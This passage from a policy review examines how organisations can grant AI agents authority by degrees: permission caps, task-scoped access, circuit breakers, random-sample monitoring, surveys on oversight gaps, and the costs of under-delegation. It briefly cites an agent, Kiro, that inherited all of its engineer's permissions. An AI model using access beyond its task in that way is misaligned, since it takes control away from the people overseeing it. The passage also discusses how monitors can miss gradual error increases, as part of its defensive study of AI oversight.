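Tomašev and colleagues propose several more ways to grant authority by degrees. Agents that have earned little trust would face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight. In high-stakes work, an agent would receive access only when a task requires it and lose that access when the task ends. An agent that delegates part of a job to another could pass on only the permissions for that part. A permission could also specify the operation, such as reading certain rows of a table without changing them. Under limits like these, Kiro might still have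 fixed its bug, but it could hardly have inherited all of its engineer's permissions.

Tomašev and colleagues also want authority to lapse automatically. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, a "circuit breaker" would cancel the agent's active permissions and those of any agents working for it. This is faster than waiting for a person, but it depends on the monitor. If the monitor is too sensitive, it will keep halting useful work, and staff may switch it off. An abrupt halt can also leave a payment run half finished, which is why Article 14's phrase about a safe state matters. The framework is designed mainly for markets in which agents hire other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues have not tested it.

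*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, makes a similar proposal for ordinary offices. Every AI output has a named human owner, and tasks move up or down between levels of autonomy according to measurable criteria. Bara has not tested this in the field either. The criteria for moving down are the most useful part, because managers find it easier to reduce a system's authority if they agreed when to do so before the system had a success they wanted to defend.

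Monitoring has to continue after the system is given full authority. If the agency checks 300 random decisions a month and the rate of serious errors jumps to 1%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing one. If serious errors double from 20 a month to 40, the chance is about 21%. Random checks catch a sharp rise in errors quickly but can miss a gradual one for months, so the agency also needs to read the complaints and appeals it receives.

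### How many organisations are ready

Most figures on this topic come from firms that sell advice, audits or security products. These figures measure monitoring or policies rather than whether authority matched the evidence. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, a March 2026 survey by the consultancy EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which is responsible for a certification standard for AI agents, found that 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end and only 17% monitored exchanges between agents.

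Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, a security vendor. Organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their agents but actively monitored 47.1% of those they had deployed. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi treat the difference as a gap between perceived and real control, but confidence and the share of agents monitored are not directly comparable. A company that monitors the agent that moves money but not the one that books meeting rooms could have good reason to be confident.

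IBM's 2026 study of data breaches covered 602 organisations. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy. They also report that the share of organisations requiring IT approval before anyone deploys an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%. If the question and the mix of organisations stayed the same, that fall is more informative than the percentages themselves, because any bias from the sponsor should affect both years about equally.

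The US Government Accountability Office examined AI inventories at 20 federal agencies and found that only five had comprehensive data for every use, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi. An agency can't review the authority of a system it hasn't listed, and the memorandum's safeguards depend on agencies identifying their high-impact uses. However, an incomplete inventory doesn't prove that an agency delegated too much authority.

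### Governance on paper

One objection to all such requirements is that they reward paperwork. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe organisations that have policies, ethics boards and vendor assessments but cannot prove that anybody enforces them. In another survey they cite, half of organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. Many of these organisations would be rated as mature on a questionnaire that gives a point for each document.

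The objection applies well to maturity scores but rather less well to the laws. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi claim that the EU AI Act, like other existing frameworks, sets policy but provides no way to enforce it while a system is running. Yet Article 14 requires a working way to interrupt the system, which someone can test by using it. They propose software that would check each AI interaction against the organisation's rules and keep a tamper-evident record, but they have not tested it, and even a perfect record would not make up for a worthless approval.

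Organisations can replace much of the paperwork with demonstrations. Staff can stop the system on a normal working day and time how long it takes. They can also add known errors to reviewers' cases without warning, request recent logs, or submit an appeal and see who answers. OpenAI had a written 30-minute deadline for severe alerts, but staff may have missed it by a wide margin in September, if California's account is right.

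Some paperwork is useful, though. When a manager signs a tolerance before the pilot, a bad result is harder to excuse later. Outsiders can tell how far Zillow's results had drifted because the company had published its target.

### The cost of withholding authority

Another objection is that caution also does harm. Bara writes that teams delegate either too little or too much, and that both failures stay invisible until the consequences surface. Under-delegation probably takes longer to notice, because someone wrongly refused by software may complain or sue, while someone who waits three extra weeks for a correct decision has no incident to report. None of the incident collections in this review counts people affected by such delays.

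Withholding authority from the software can do a lot of harm. Suppose the agency's staff currently make serious errors in 0.2% of the 50,000 monthly decisions, or 100 a month, and the software would make 50. The software fails the tolerance of 20, but without it there are 50 more serious errors every month. If staff approval also delays each decision by two days, claimants together wait an extra 100,000 days a month. A two-day delay hardly matters for a refund on a pair of shoes, but it can lead to eviction if the claimant needs the money for rent. Michigan's backlog of fraud investigations after MiDAS left honest claimants waiting.

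A tolerance for errors should therefore start from how well the existing process works, as the American impact assessment does. Many organisations have never measured their staff's errors as carefully as they would demand for software, and they would have to check both in the same way. The comparison also has to include who bears the errors. Fifty mistakes spread across all claimants may be easier to put right than fifty that fall on one small group.

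Claims about what is lost by waiting should be checked as carefully as claims about safety, because they often come from people who want the system. The Australian government budgeted for more than ten times the savings that Robodebt delivered.

Keeping staff in charge of everything can be the worst option. Bara cites a guide for software teams which reports that senior developers performed about 19% worse on complex tasks with AI help, because checking its work took so long. The figure is second-hand and may reflect older tools. But where checking takes longer than doing the work, an organisation that isn't ready to grant authority may do better not to use AI for that task.

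Tomašev and colleagues suggest a threshold below which tasks are too short, predictable and unimportant to justify the cost of elaborate controls. A shop that lets software issue £5 vouchers needs a spending cap and someone to check the total each week, but not 7,500 expert reviews, which at 15 minutes each would cost more than the vouchers.

Delay is hardest to justify when it could cause deaths. A hospital alarm is useless if it needs approval before it sounds, and OMB is right to allow waivers when a safeguard would increase the risk. For most decisions in this review, delay would not have endangered lives. The Australian government, for example, could have spent another year testing Robodebt's method before collecting the debts, with little harm beyond the effect on the budget.
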